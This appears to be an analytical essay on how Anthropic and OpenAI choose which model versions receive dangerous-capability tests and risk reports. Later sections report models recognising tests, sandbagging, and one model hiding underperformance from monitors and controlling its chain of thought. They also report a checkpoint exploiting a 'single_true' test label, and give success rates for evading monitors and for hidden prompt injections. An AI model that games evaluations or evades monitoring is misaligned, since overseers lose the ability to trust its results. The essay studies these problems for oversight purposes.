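The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) focuses on two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2, and covers Anthropic's other models together in about a page. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives the report's coverage date as 15 July and mentions another internal model, Model 1, which was broadly similar to Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview.

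Focusing on the strongest models makes sense if weaker models pose the same risks to a lesser degree. That assumption is fairly safe for capabilities but less so for misalignment, because a weaker model that Anthropic trained differently could be more inclined to deceive its users, even if it was less able to do serious damage.

Anthropic told Axios that Model 2, the most capable model in the report, was one of many exploratory versions it trains but does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). But Anthropic's staff used the model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. A misaligned model used this way could affect later models through the code and data it produced, so a policy that covered only released models would have missed an important source of risk.

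Model 2 also shows how hard it is to express a gain in capability as one number. On a general capability index, it was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, a lead that Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8% against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic did not give the model a broad range of general skills. A numerical trigger based on the index could have missed a large gain in research ability, which was the area that mattered.

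Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on the same research test, higher than the newer Mythos 5. Anthropic therefore cannot assume that the latest model in a group is the strongest at every dangerous task. If it uses one model's assessment to cover several others, it may have to choose a different model for each risk.

### Anthropic's reasons for the change

Anthropic's main argument for rewriting the policy was about competition. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other companies did. In version 3.0, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might become less safe. It therefore separated its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not promise to follow alone.

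This may explain why Anthropic made its promises about safeguards less binding, but it is not a good explanation for dropping the fourfold trigger. A competitor's recklessness does not make it harder for Anthropic to compare two of its own models. Testing is a burden, but a much smaller one than pausing development.

Anthropic's doubts about measurement are more relevant. It wrote in version 3.0 that it could not specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. Two weeks earlier, when it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it had acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had passed one of its thresholds for automated AI research. Doing so required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". A fourfold rule can determine when an assessment happens, but its precision is less useful if the assessment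 ends in a subjective decision.

Anthropic also wanted to examine its models more thoroughly and less often. It explained in version 3.4 that it holds Risk Reports to a higher standard than system cards and expects them to stay useful for several months. Anthropic (2026) also said, when announcing the rewrite, that it wanted its decisions to be more transparent and accountable. These are good reasons for a periodic report, but Anthropic could have published one and still kept a numerical trigger for tests between reports.

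### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 of its policy took effect. It published its analysis of the model's misalignment risk on 7 April, when it announced the model. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that this was probably later than the policy required.

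The post's stronger argument is that several of Anthropic's launch partners, a group that included Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, had already been using the model for weeks. If that counted as public deployment, Anthropic should have published its analysis when their access began. Anthropic could reply that public deployment started only on 7 April, when it announced that more than 40 further organisations would have access. But that release was not open to everyone either, and the post finds no principled reason to treat it differently from the partners' earlier access.

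The author was less sure whether Anthropic had broken the 30-day rule for internal models. Anthropic published the analysis 42 days after it began using Mythos Preview, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic determines that a model meets the conditions. The policy set no deadline for that decision, so a company could comply with the rule by delaying it.

The wording of version 3.0 was also disputed. It covered internal models that posed "significant risks above and beyond" those of public models, which could mean that the total risk had to be large, or only that the increase did. Anthropic had rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models", so whether version 3.0 covered it could have depended on the reading.

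Version 3.4 is clearer on this last point, because its test is whether a model's risks "significantly exceed" those of earlier models. But it still does not define public deployment, and the 30 days still begin when Anthropic makes its own determination. Version 2.2 would have avoided both problems, since its trigger did not depend on deployment and Anthropic aimed to complete testing within about a month of a model reaching the standard.

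The post's author conceded that much of this was nitpicking and that the details probably mattered little for the risk of catastrophe. The word "significantly" did not stop Anthropic from acting. It judged Mythos Preview significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, and its system card has a section on how the new model changes the latest Risk Report's analysis. But Mythos Preview was an easy case because it was so much more capable. The wording will matter more for a model that is only somewhat better than its predecessor.

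### Does judgement weaken the commitment?

Mowshowitz argues more broadly that safety policies were originally meant to settle in advance what a company would do if a model reached a certain level. He now expects Anthropic to change a threshold, or find some other way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that a company may relax its rules when it has good evidence, but thinks it should need much stronger evidence than it does now, especially when a decision is imminent. In his view, a company should sometimes follow a rule and accept the consequences, even after deciding the rule is mistaken.

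In version 3.0, a model would reach Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic reworded this in April and again on 8 July, a week before the August report's coverage date. The July version makes clear that steady progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. Anthropic said it wanted to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, which is reasonable, and Mowshowitz considered the new wording acceptable. But when a company revises a threshold shortly before reporting on its models, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting a mistake or changing the threshold so that a model doesn't cross it.

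The same difficulty applies to the trigger for a separate analysis. Anthropic decides whether a model is significantly more capable after seeing it, when the company may want to release it. Under a fourfold rule, Anthropic would at least have had to defend a measurement.

However, that measurement was never very objective. Version 2.2 described effective compute as an open research question and said Anthropic might replace it with another metric. A company that wanted to avoid a full assessment could have chosen a favourable set of tests and reported a gain of 3.9 times. Judgement can also lead to more caution than the rules require. Anthropic published its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 even though it had determined that the model did not cross the threshold that would have required a similar document. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed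 a threshold, even when it technically falls short. He had been sceptical of Risk Reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed a good deal of alarming information that it could have withheld.

The value of a judgement then depends on who can check it. Version 3.4 provides for an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer checks only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, such as publishing a Risk Report on time, and not whether it was right to call a model's gain insignificant. A full external review of a Risk Report is required only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and omits information that an outside researcher would need to assess the risk. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, has been able to request a review in other cases, but it did not request one for the August report.

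## Which version of a model is actually tested?

A developer that decides to assess a model must also choose which version to test. The version on sale is often a poor choice for measuring dangerous capabilities, because its refusals can hide knowledge that someone could still get by finding a jailbreak, or by stealing the weights and training the refusals away. A base model may refuse less, but it can fail a long laboratory or hacking task because it follows instructions poorly.

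Developers therefore often test a version they don't plan to sell and apply the result to the one they do, so even a flagship model's rating can rest partly on tests of another version.

### The rules on elicitation

Under section 3.1 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tries to approximate everything that the attackers in its threat model could get out of the model it plans to release. Its tests should use:

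- the most capable system settings;
- a version that almost never refuses the test questions on safety grounds, which may have to be a separate variant;
- the best scaffolding available at the time;
- elicitation that matches the access people will have, such as fine-tuning if OpenAI is going to release the weights.

Because of the last condition, the same weights could need different tests depending on how OpenAI releases them. An attacker who can download a model can train it on anything. If OpenAI offers the model only through its own servers and doesn't allow fine-tuning, most attackers can only write prompts and build software around it.

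Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required testers to make the more pessimistic assumption that jailbreaks and theft of the weights were possible. They therefore had to test models without harmlessness training or other safety mechanisms that could hide a capability. At a minimum, Anthropic would fine-tune the test version to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. It would also consider how much a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, further fine-tuning and expert prompting.

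A thief can fine-tune a stolen model even if its customers can't, so Anthropic had to think about fine-tuning in every comprehensive assessment. OpenAI mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do before releasing a model's weights. But Anthropic required only basic fine-tuning, which makes a model cooperative without teaching it anything new about pathogens. It promised no more than to "consider" other kinds of fine-tuning.

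Anthropic also left some safety margin in case a customer modified the model through Anthropic's fine-tuning products, or someone stole and modified it in the months after testing. It considered only techniques that a moderately resourced group could use, and acknowledged that the effects of these future changes were very difficult to estimate.

All these rules concern capability. To find out how often customers will receive harmful answers, a developer should test the version that customers use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August versions of Sol and Luna, reports the models' safety at their lowest reasoning settings, which account for the vast majority of use, and their capabilities at maximum reasoning effort.

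Safety results can also depend on where a model runs. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on its chat website, claude.ai, where the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation) includes safety instructions. A business that builds on the same model with a different system prompt might not get the same improvement.

### How system cards deal with refusals

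The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first that OpenAI published under the April 2025 framework, shows how much capability a model's refusals can hide. One test used long-form questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat. Helpful-only versions of both models scored above 20% on every stage, while the versions OpenAI planned to launch refused all the operational planning steps.

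On another test of fixing errors in laboratory protocols, a helpful-only o3 with web browsing was the only version to beat the median expert score of 42%. No version reached the experts' consensus score of 54%. OpenAI rated both models below High in biology, although it thought its models were close to that threshold.

In its tests for the High threshold in biology, OpenAI left GPT-6 Astra's refusals in place, then calculated a second score that counted each refusal as a success.

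| Test for High | Unadjusted score | Refusals counted as successes | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

OpenAI concluded that Astra was above the threshold on three of the four tests. The unadjusted scores would have put Astra above the threshold on only two, so OpenAI must have used the adjusted scores. It treated the model as High as a precaution.

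Astra needed the adjustment to reach the threshold on the tacit-knowledge test, which covers practical know-how that is hard to find in writing. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions, and the two scores differ by 16 questions. Astra got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86%. It would have reached the threshold without the adjustment by getting 10 of the 16 right, which seems likely unless they were much harder than the rest.

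Section 3.1 calls for a version that rarely refuses, but Astra refused often on this test. Counting refusals as successes is a reasonable substitute because it should overstate the model's knowledge. The resulting score could still understate that knowledge if OpenAI's probes for identifying refusals missed some, for instance because the model gave a vague answer.

The method's main weakness is that refusing more questions can raise a model's adjusted score. A model that refused every question would score 100%. This makes variants hard to compare. In August, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 82.97% on the tacit-knowledge test after adjustment, higher than the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol, possibly because they refused different numbers of questions. OpenAI attributed most of the large jumps in Astra's reported scores to safety training rather than greater capability.

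For the Critical threshold, OpenAI also tested a helpful-only version of Astra. It reports scores for both versions on three new tests in which a model must predict the results of unpublished laboratory experiments.

| Test for Critical | Astra | Helpful-only version | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into mammalian cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
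| Evolution of bacterial viruses and plasmids (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on the protein test. Refusals may not have been much of an obstacle on these tasks, which look like ordinary data analysis. For the protein test, OpenAI used the higher of the two scores in its table of results. This is sensible because a helpful-only model is itself a variant, and the training that removes its refusals could also reduce its skill. OpenAI set provisional thresholds after surveying 14 outside experts. Neither version came close to any of them, so the choice of version did not affect the decision.

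Anthropic has used helpful-only versions to test whether its models could run an online influence campaign on their own. The fully trained Claude Opus 5 refused these tasks, and Anthropic found the helpful-only version well below the capability needed for an autonomous operation. The second result is much stronger evidence than the refusal, because it should still hold if somebody gets past the safety training.

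The safeguards around a model can interfere with capability testing as much as its refusals can. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share a model, reports the capability evaluations under the name Mythos 5. Testing Fable 5 on biology could have been misleading, because Claude Opus 4.8 answers in its place on sensitive topics, so the score would have partly measured Opus 4.8.

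### Adler's case for task-specific testing

A helpful-only model will help with a dangerous task, but it may not have been trained to do it well. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025) that developers should also train versions specifically for abilities such as designing novel bioweapons, to see how far an attacker could push the model. He wrote that only OpenAI had committed to doing this, and that public reports gave limited evidence that it had followed through.

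OpenAI had tested fine-tuned versions of only its older, less capable models, according to an April 2025 Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini mentioned that a fine-tuned GPT-4o could solve one biological task, but gave no such result for newer models. OpenAI responded that there was no standard requirement to fine-tune models for testing, and that it followed best practices and documented them openly.

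Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reports that Adler praised OpenAI for setting "such a high bar" but said the public deserved to know if the company was not meeting it.

OpenAI published version 2 of its framework in the same month. Adler criticised it for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, as Fortune (2025) reported. Section 3.1 largely supports this claim. If OpenAI does not plan to release a model's weights or offer fine-tuning, testing a helpful-only version with good scaffolding seems to satisfy the rule.

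One reader replied to Adler's post that the most capable version of a model does not yet exist when the developer releases it, because other people later build better scaffolding. Adler agreed in general, but pointed out that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and do not seem to test those either. Another commenter, who had helped start work on dangerous-capability testing in 2022, said colleagues had given assurances then that testing would eventually include fine-tuning, but this was still not the norm almost three years later.

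How much this matters for a closed model depends largely on security. If nobody outside the company can train the model, a task-specific version shows what a thief, rather than a customer, could do. It is also expensive to make, since it needs custom datasets and outside experts, and it leaves the developer with a more dangerous model to protect. But it gives a better estimate of the model's upper limit, which would be useful for any company that worries about theft or plans to offer fine-tuning later.

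Later evidence suggests that OpenAI has followed the narrower rule in version 2. OpenAI tested whether adversarial fine-tuning could bring gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025, to the High level in biology or cybersecurity, and METR (2025) reviewed that testing. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's example of custom post-training was creating a helpful-only model. Astra's biology results come from the model itself and a helpful-only version, and OpenAI acknowledges that further fine-tuning could bring out more capability than its tests did.

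### Late checkpoints

Developers may also test a model before they finish training it. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI ran automated evaluations on intermediate checkpoints and then a final automated round on the launch candidates. Outside assessors received both early checkpoints and launch candidates, but METR's 15-day study of the models' autonomous capabilities used earlier checkpoints. A final automated round can show whether scores on those tests have changed, but it can't replace two weeks of work by people looking for problems that no benchmark yet covers.

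In the Financial Times report, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it bad practice to release a different model from the one the company had evaluated. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

Whether the tested version is close enough to the released one depends on what changes between them. The last rounds of post-training might make a model refuse more often, which would affect the results of a safety test on the released model but not what the model knows. They might also make it use tools better or reason for longer, either of which could raise its score on a hacking test.

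All the cybersecurity results in OpenAI's system card for the August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna come from "near-final, representative checkpoints". OpenAI treated these checkpoints as equivalent to the released models because it did no further training designed to advance cyber capabilities after saving them.

This evidence is useful, but it describes the purpose of the training, not its effect. Training that makes a model better at ordinary programming could also make it better at finding vulnerabilities. A short rerun of the automated cyber tests on the final models would have been more convincing.

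The cybersecurity rating for the August models depended on the July models too. OpenAI judged the August models to be below Critical because the checkpoints performed similarly to the July models, which were below Critical. So OpenAI had to assume that the checkpoints were no more dangerous than the July models, and that the final models were no more dangerous than the checkpoints. The risk of error at either step is small if the July models were far below Critical, but it grows as a model family approaches the threshold.

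OpenAI's biology results give some idea of how much scores can change between two versions of a model. On a test of predicting which proteins will bind to a target, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% in July and 5.27% in August, against an indicative threshold of 30%. On a DNA design test, it scored 13.7% and then 12.55%, against a threshold of 90%. When scores are this far below the threshold, testing a late checkpoint is good enough if the final model's scores differ by no more than these did. A two-point difference would matter much more for a model only one point below the threshold.

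However, OpenAI later found a flaw in the protein test. The test gave the model five candidate proteins, only one of which would bind, and did not tell it how many to look for. Transcripts from OpenAI's work on Astra showed that some interim checkpoints had worked out the number from a software label that included the phrase "single_true". Astra itself scored 0%. OpenAI retired the test, partly because of this flaw. Two checkpoints with the same knowledge of biology could have scored differently because only one noticed the label.

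### Models that recognise tests

Models can also pick up clues that they are being tested. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how OpenAI will grade, reward or monitor it. If the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean, OpenAI calls this "oversight gaming". OpenAI can measure metagaming only when the model writes that reasoning in its chain of thought, so its figures could miss some cases.

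A model that detects that it is being tested may behave better in the test than elsewhere. This causes the most trouble for tests of behaviour, such as tests of whether a model respects security restrictions. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

Tests based on real work should be harder for a model to recognise as tests. In a simulation that used more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, although a simulation can still contain clues that it is not real.

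A model might deliberately underperform on capability tests, which researchers call sandbagging. This makes a low score weaker evidence that the model lacks a skill, though a high score is still good evidence that it has one. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, found that o3 sandbagged in one evaluation even when its instructions gave it no goal to pursue. METR saw no sign of deliberate sandbagging in o3's outputs but warned that the outputs might not reveal it.

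By September 2026 the models had become harder to check. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors detecting it. This is evidence that Astra can hide underperformance when instructed to, but not that it held back on the biology or cybersecurity tests.

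Sandbagging is a particular problem for inherited results because training can change how a model responds to a test. If a parent model sandbags on a biology test and a fine-tuned variant does not, the variant will appear to have gained a dangerous skill that the parent already had. If only the variant sandbags, it will look weaker and safer than its parent. A helpful-only version could differ from the released model in the same way because it was trained differently. A developer would need to know how each version responds to being tested before treating their scores as comparable.

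OpenAI's framework lists two possible responses to sandbagging. OpenAI could find a way to elicit the model's full ability, or assume a cautious upper bound on what the model would have scored. The task-specific fine-tuning that Adler recommends might achieve the first, because it trains the model directly to do well. The second resembles OpenAI's existing practice of counting refusals as successes. But OpenAI can usually identify a refusal, whereas a deliberately wrong answer may look just like an honest mistake.

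## Do smaller, faster and longer-thinking versions get their own assessment?

Smaller and faster models usually get some dangerous-capability tests of their own, but developers often compare them with a larger model in the same family to decide whether they cross the more serious risk thresholds. Settings that make a model think for longer have had less attention. OpenAI has released several without a separate system card, reasoning that they use the same weights as a model it had already tested.

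### OpenAI's smaller models

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes six versions of GPT-5, which launched in August 2025. In ChatGPT, a router sends each question either to a fast model called main or to a slower reasoning model called thinking. Each has a mini version, which takes over when a user reaches a usage limit. Developers can also use nano, an even smaller reasoning model. ChatGPT's pro setting runs the thinking model with extra computation in parallel.

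| Version | Dangerous-capability tests OpenAI discusses | Named in the biology safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Biology, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Yes |
| Thinking, pro setting | Biology | Yes |
| Thinking-mini | Cybersecurity, one software-engineering test | Yes |
| Thinking-nano | None | No |
| Main | None | No |
| Main-mini | None | No |

OpenAI treated the thinking model as High in biology and chemistry. It had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, but it thought the model was "on the cusp" and wanted to be ready for future updates. OpenAI did not announce a separate biology decision for mini, but it gave mini the same protections. It trained both models to withhold dangerous biological information, ran automated monitors on all their traffic, and planned to ban users who tried to make a biological threat. On difficult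 prompts from red-teamers with biology PhDs, mini gave a safe answer 93.6% of the time and the thinking model 92.1%.

Giving mini the same safeguards was cautious, but it is unclear why OpenAI did not name the other three versions. Nano probably had too little factual knowledge to matter. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall without web access, it got 11% of questions right, compared with 22% for mini and 55% for the thinking model. But main scored 46%, so it had most of the thinking model's factual knowledge, though not its ability to reason at length. Based on OpenAI's description, the monitors would not have checked a biology question that the router sent to main. OpenAI may have had good evidence that main was well below High, but it did not discuss any.

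OpenAI has since been more explicit about its smaller models. GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model from May 2026, has its own system card, and OpenAI tested it without the safeguards used in deployment. In July, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity, including Luna, the cheapest, and adapted the safeguards to each model's capabilities.

OpenAI covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in one system card with a single Preparedness assessment, but rates each model separately. Their ratings differ in AI self-improvement, so a shared rating would have overrated Sol or underrated Astra in that area.

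### Safety levels within the Claude families

In 2025 Anthropic released each model under an AI Safety Level (ASL), a set of safety and security measures that gets stricter as models become more capable. ASL-3 was meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological and similar weapons. Claude Sonnet 4 had ASL-2 safeguards, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had ASL-3.

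Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and faster model, followed in October 2025. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2025) describes "rule-out" tests, all automated, which aimed to confirm that the model did not need ASL-3. Anthropic ran no trials with human participants and no expert red-teaming on weapons. It had arranged government testing before release for earlier models, but did not do so for Haiku 4.5 because it did not consider it a frontier model. This fits version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which reserved comprehensive assessments for notably more capable models.

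Anthropic still took some care with elicitation. It tested several snapshots of the model, including helpful-only ones, reported the results of the snapshot that did best on most tests, and compared them with Sonnet 4's.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Errors in laboratory protocols | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Reading scientific figures | 0.49 | 0.40 |
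| Long virology task 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Hard software-engineering problems | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | 15 of 32 | 22 of 32 |

Anthropic concluded that Haiku 4.5 was about as capable as Sonnet 4 and released it under ASL-2. On the first long virology task, however, Haiku 4.5 scored closer to Opus 4.1, an ASL-3 model that scored 0.85, than to Sonnet 4. Anthropic discounted this result because Haiku 4.5 did so badly on the second task, particularly at designing genetic sequences, and therefore was not reliably good at such work. That is a fair reading of the two scores, but nobody with expertise in virology worked with the model to find out why two similar tasks had such different results. Purely automated assessments are weakest at explaining such differences.

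By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons for someone with a basic technical background, and CB-2 covers the development of new ones. In its Transparency Hub summaries, Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it came to these conclusions in different ways.

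| | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons (CB-1) | Reached: as capable as earlier models at CB-1 | Reached: scored close to Opus 5.5 on three automated tests | Reached: matched or beat Sonnet 5 on four automated tests |
| New weapons (CB-2) | Not reached: own tests and expert red-teaming | Not reached: less capable than Opus 5.5 | Not reached: less capable than several models below CB-2 |
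| Automated AI research | Below threshold: own tests, with outside testing by METR | Below, because Opus 5.5 is | Below, because Opus 5.5 is |
| Biology safeguards | Broader set | Same as Opus 5 | Same as Opus 5 |

The smaller models' most important negative findings rest on the results for Opus 5.5. If Opus 5.5 cannot substitute for Anthropic's researchers, a model that is worse at the same work cannot either. Anthropic measured Opus 5.5 at 55.8% on an internal test built from engineering problems its staff had solved, and thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85%. With a gap that large, the finding would hold for Sonnet 5.5 even if the comparison with Opus 5.5 considerably underestimated it, and the margin for Haiku 5.5 is larger still.

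The comparison for biology affected which safeguards Sonnet 5.5 received. Sonnet 5.5 is slightly behind Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's general capability index, at 167.93 against 169.12, and close to it on the three automated tests for CB-1. But Anthropic estimated that Sonnet 5.5 was well below Opus 5.5 at developing new weapons, partly because it struggled with long, open-ended research tasks. Anthropic therefore gave it the same safeguards as Opus 5 instead of the broader ones on Opus 5.5, which also restrict some legitimate biology research. If the estimate is too low, users of Sonnet 5.5 can get research help that Anthropic withholds from users of Opus 5.5, even though both models are on the same side of every threshold.

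Haiku 5.5 did better than Claude Opus 5 on one part of one biology test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences. It then had trouble using its predictions to design new sequences, so the result probably does not add much risk. But it does show that a model that is less capable on most tests can still do better on some, and an assessor has to look for these exceptions individually.

Anthropic relied on similar comparisons earlier in the year. In June, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 noted that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compared that model with the more capable Fable 5. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepted that Opus 5 should count as past a threshold if earlier models do, and as short of it if a similarly capable model falls short. But he wanted confirmation that being "half the price and somewhat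 faster" did not change the answer. He also disliked the basis for the comparison on autonomy, where models already score so highly that the tests no longer distinguish between them.

### Is a smaller model safer?

Smaller models generally know less, but they are not always less skilled. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini, which is smaller than o3, answered 20% of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly, while o3 answered 49%. But according to OpenAI, the security company Pattern Labs found the two models much closer in hacking ability.

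| Pattern Labs' measure | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 51% |
| Attacking simulated networks | 29% | 25% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 29% | 34% |
| Easy challenges solved | 16 of 19 | 14 of 19 |
| Medium challenges solved | 7 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Hard challenges solved | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they give no reason to think o4-mini was the safer of the two in cybersecurity. OpenAI had tested both models and judged both below High, so those judgments did not depend on the assumption.

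GPT-5's smaller reasoning model, mini, did better than the larger one on OpenAI's cyber range, a set of simulated networks for the model to break into. Without hints, the larger model solved none of the five scenarios, while mini solved one of the easier ones in 2 of 30 attempts. With hints, mini became the first OpenAI model to break into a simulated online shop. OpenAI thought this was probably because mini usually worked for longer. Mini was still far below OpenAI's High capability threshold, but testing only the larger model and applying its result to mini would have underestimated what the family could do.

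Biology may be different because so much of it depends on knowledge, and a small model can store less of it. Haiku 4.5's uneven results are loosely consistent with this. The gap between small and large models should shrink if the small model can search the web.

The assumption is much weaker when the larger model is older. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model of its family, as competitive with the earlier GPT-5.5 at half the cost. Haiku 5.5 came out about three months after Sonnet 5 and matched or beat it on all four automated weapons tests. In October 2025, Anthropic ruled out ASL-3 for its smallest model. A year later, it treated the next Haiku as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, which is roughly the capability ASL-3 was meant to address.

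OpenAI's cheaper line moved even faster in cybersecurity. GPT-6 Sol was rated High when it came out in September 2026, and less than two months later GPT-6.2 Sol was rated Critical, as Astra already was. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives an idea of how large this step is. It reports results from the hardest cyber range run by AISI, the UK government's AI testing body, in which models attack a well-defended corporate network. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship in July, failed every test. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12.

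A label such as "mini" or "Haiku" is poor evidence about risk. A comparison with a larger model of the same generation is better evidence, if the developer has tested both on the relevant skills. A small model that matches the previous generation's flagship should get a threshold decision at least as strict as the flagship's.

Capability is also only part of the comparison. Anthropic tested whether its models could carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When the monitor could not read the model's reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time on one test and Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time, partly because Haiku 5.5 often declined to try. The smaller model was clearly safer in this respect, but it was easier to hijack. On a benchmark of malicious instructions hidden in emails and web pages, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 7.1% of cases against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0%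 against Opus 5.5. When Haiku 5.5 was operating a computer through its screen, the figure was 24.4%. Anthropic tested these behaviours directly and noted that a less capable model can still pose a risk of this kind.

Price also matters, which is why Mowshowitz's condition about Opus 5 is a good one. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a quarter of Astra's price, and nearly matches Astra on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0. A user could give Sol four attempts at a task for the price of one attempt by Astra. If Astra succeeded 20% of the time and Sol only 6%, Sol would succeed at least once in four attempts about 22% of the time. A test that gives each model the same number of attempts would not show this.

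### Pro settings and inherited results

OpenAI ran GPT-5's dangerous-capability tests at a higher verbosity than it offered developers at the time, so it had little reason to repeat them for faster settings. There is more reason to repeat them for a pro setting, which does more with the same weights than the original tests did.

OpenAI released o3-pro without its own system card and referred readers to the o3 card, saying the underlying model was the same. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objected that the point of a *system* card is that "the model isn't the only thing that matters". He thought OpenAI might have had a good reason to skip a full assessment, such as results that had barely changed, but that it should have said so openly.

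For GPT-5, OpenAI did not repeat ordinary safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, on the pro setting because it considered the thinking model's results "strong proxies." But it did run its biology tests on pro, because extra computation could raise the scores and the model was already near the High threshold. It decided to treat the model as High with or without the extra computation.

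This seems right, because thinking for longer should not much change which requests a model refuses, but it could well change what the model can do. In its comments on the biology tests, OpenAI does not single out pro, and it names o3, ChatGPT agent and the ordinary thinking model as the top scorers on three of them, which suggests that pro's gain in biology was modest. The case for not repeating the cybersecurity tests was weaker, because mini had done much better on the cyber range by working for longer.

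OpenAI did not publish anything comparable for the next pro models. Mahajan and a co-author pointed out in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026) that GPT-5.2 Pro came out in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, both without their own cards. They had noticed this by accident, after spending $6,000 to run a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper Thinking version. Without tools, Pro scored 78.3% on the part about interpreting scientific figures, well above what they had expected. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about two months after GPT-5.2 Pro, had a comparable score with tools.

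This is one result on one skill, and reading figures is a long way from making a weapon. The post said GPT-5.4 Pro was very unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters for dangerous content would cover it anyway. It objected that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had tested Pro privately, or whether GPT-5.4 was close enough to a threshold for the exception OpenAI had made for GPT-5 to apply again.

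That exception was at least relevant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. Since the Thinking version was already at High, the question for Pro was whether the extra computation could bring it near Critical. Pro was probably far from Critical in March, but OpenAI could easily have added a sentence explaining why.

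One reader of the post defended OpenAI, arguing that the pro setting adds no new risk. On this view, a pro model is the ordinary model with software that produces several lines of reasoning and selects the best. Anyone can build a rough equivalent by asking the ordinary model the same question many times and having a model choose among the answers, so an adequate assessment of the ordinary model must already allow for attackers who do this.

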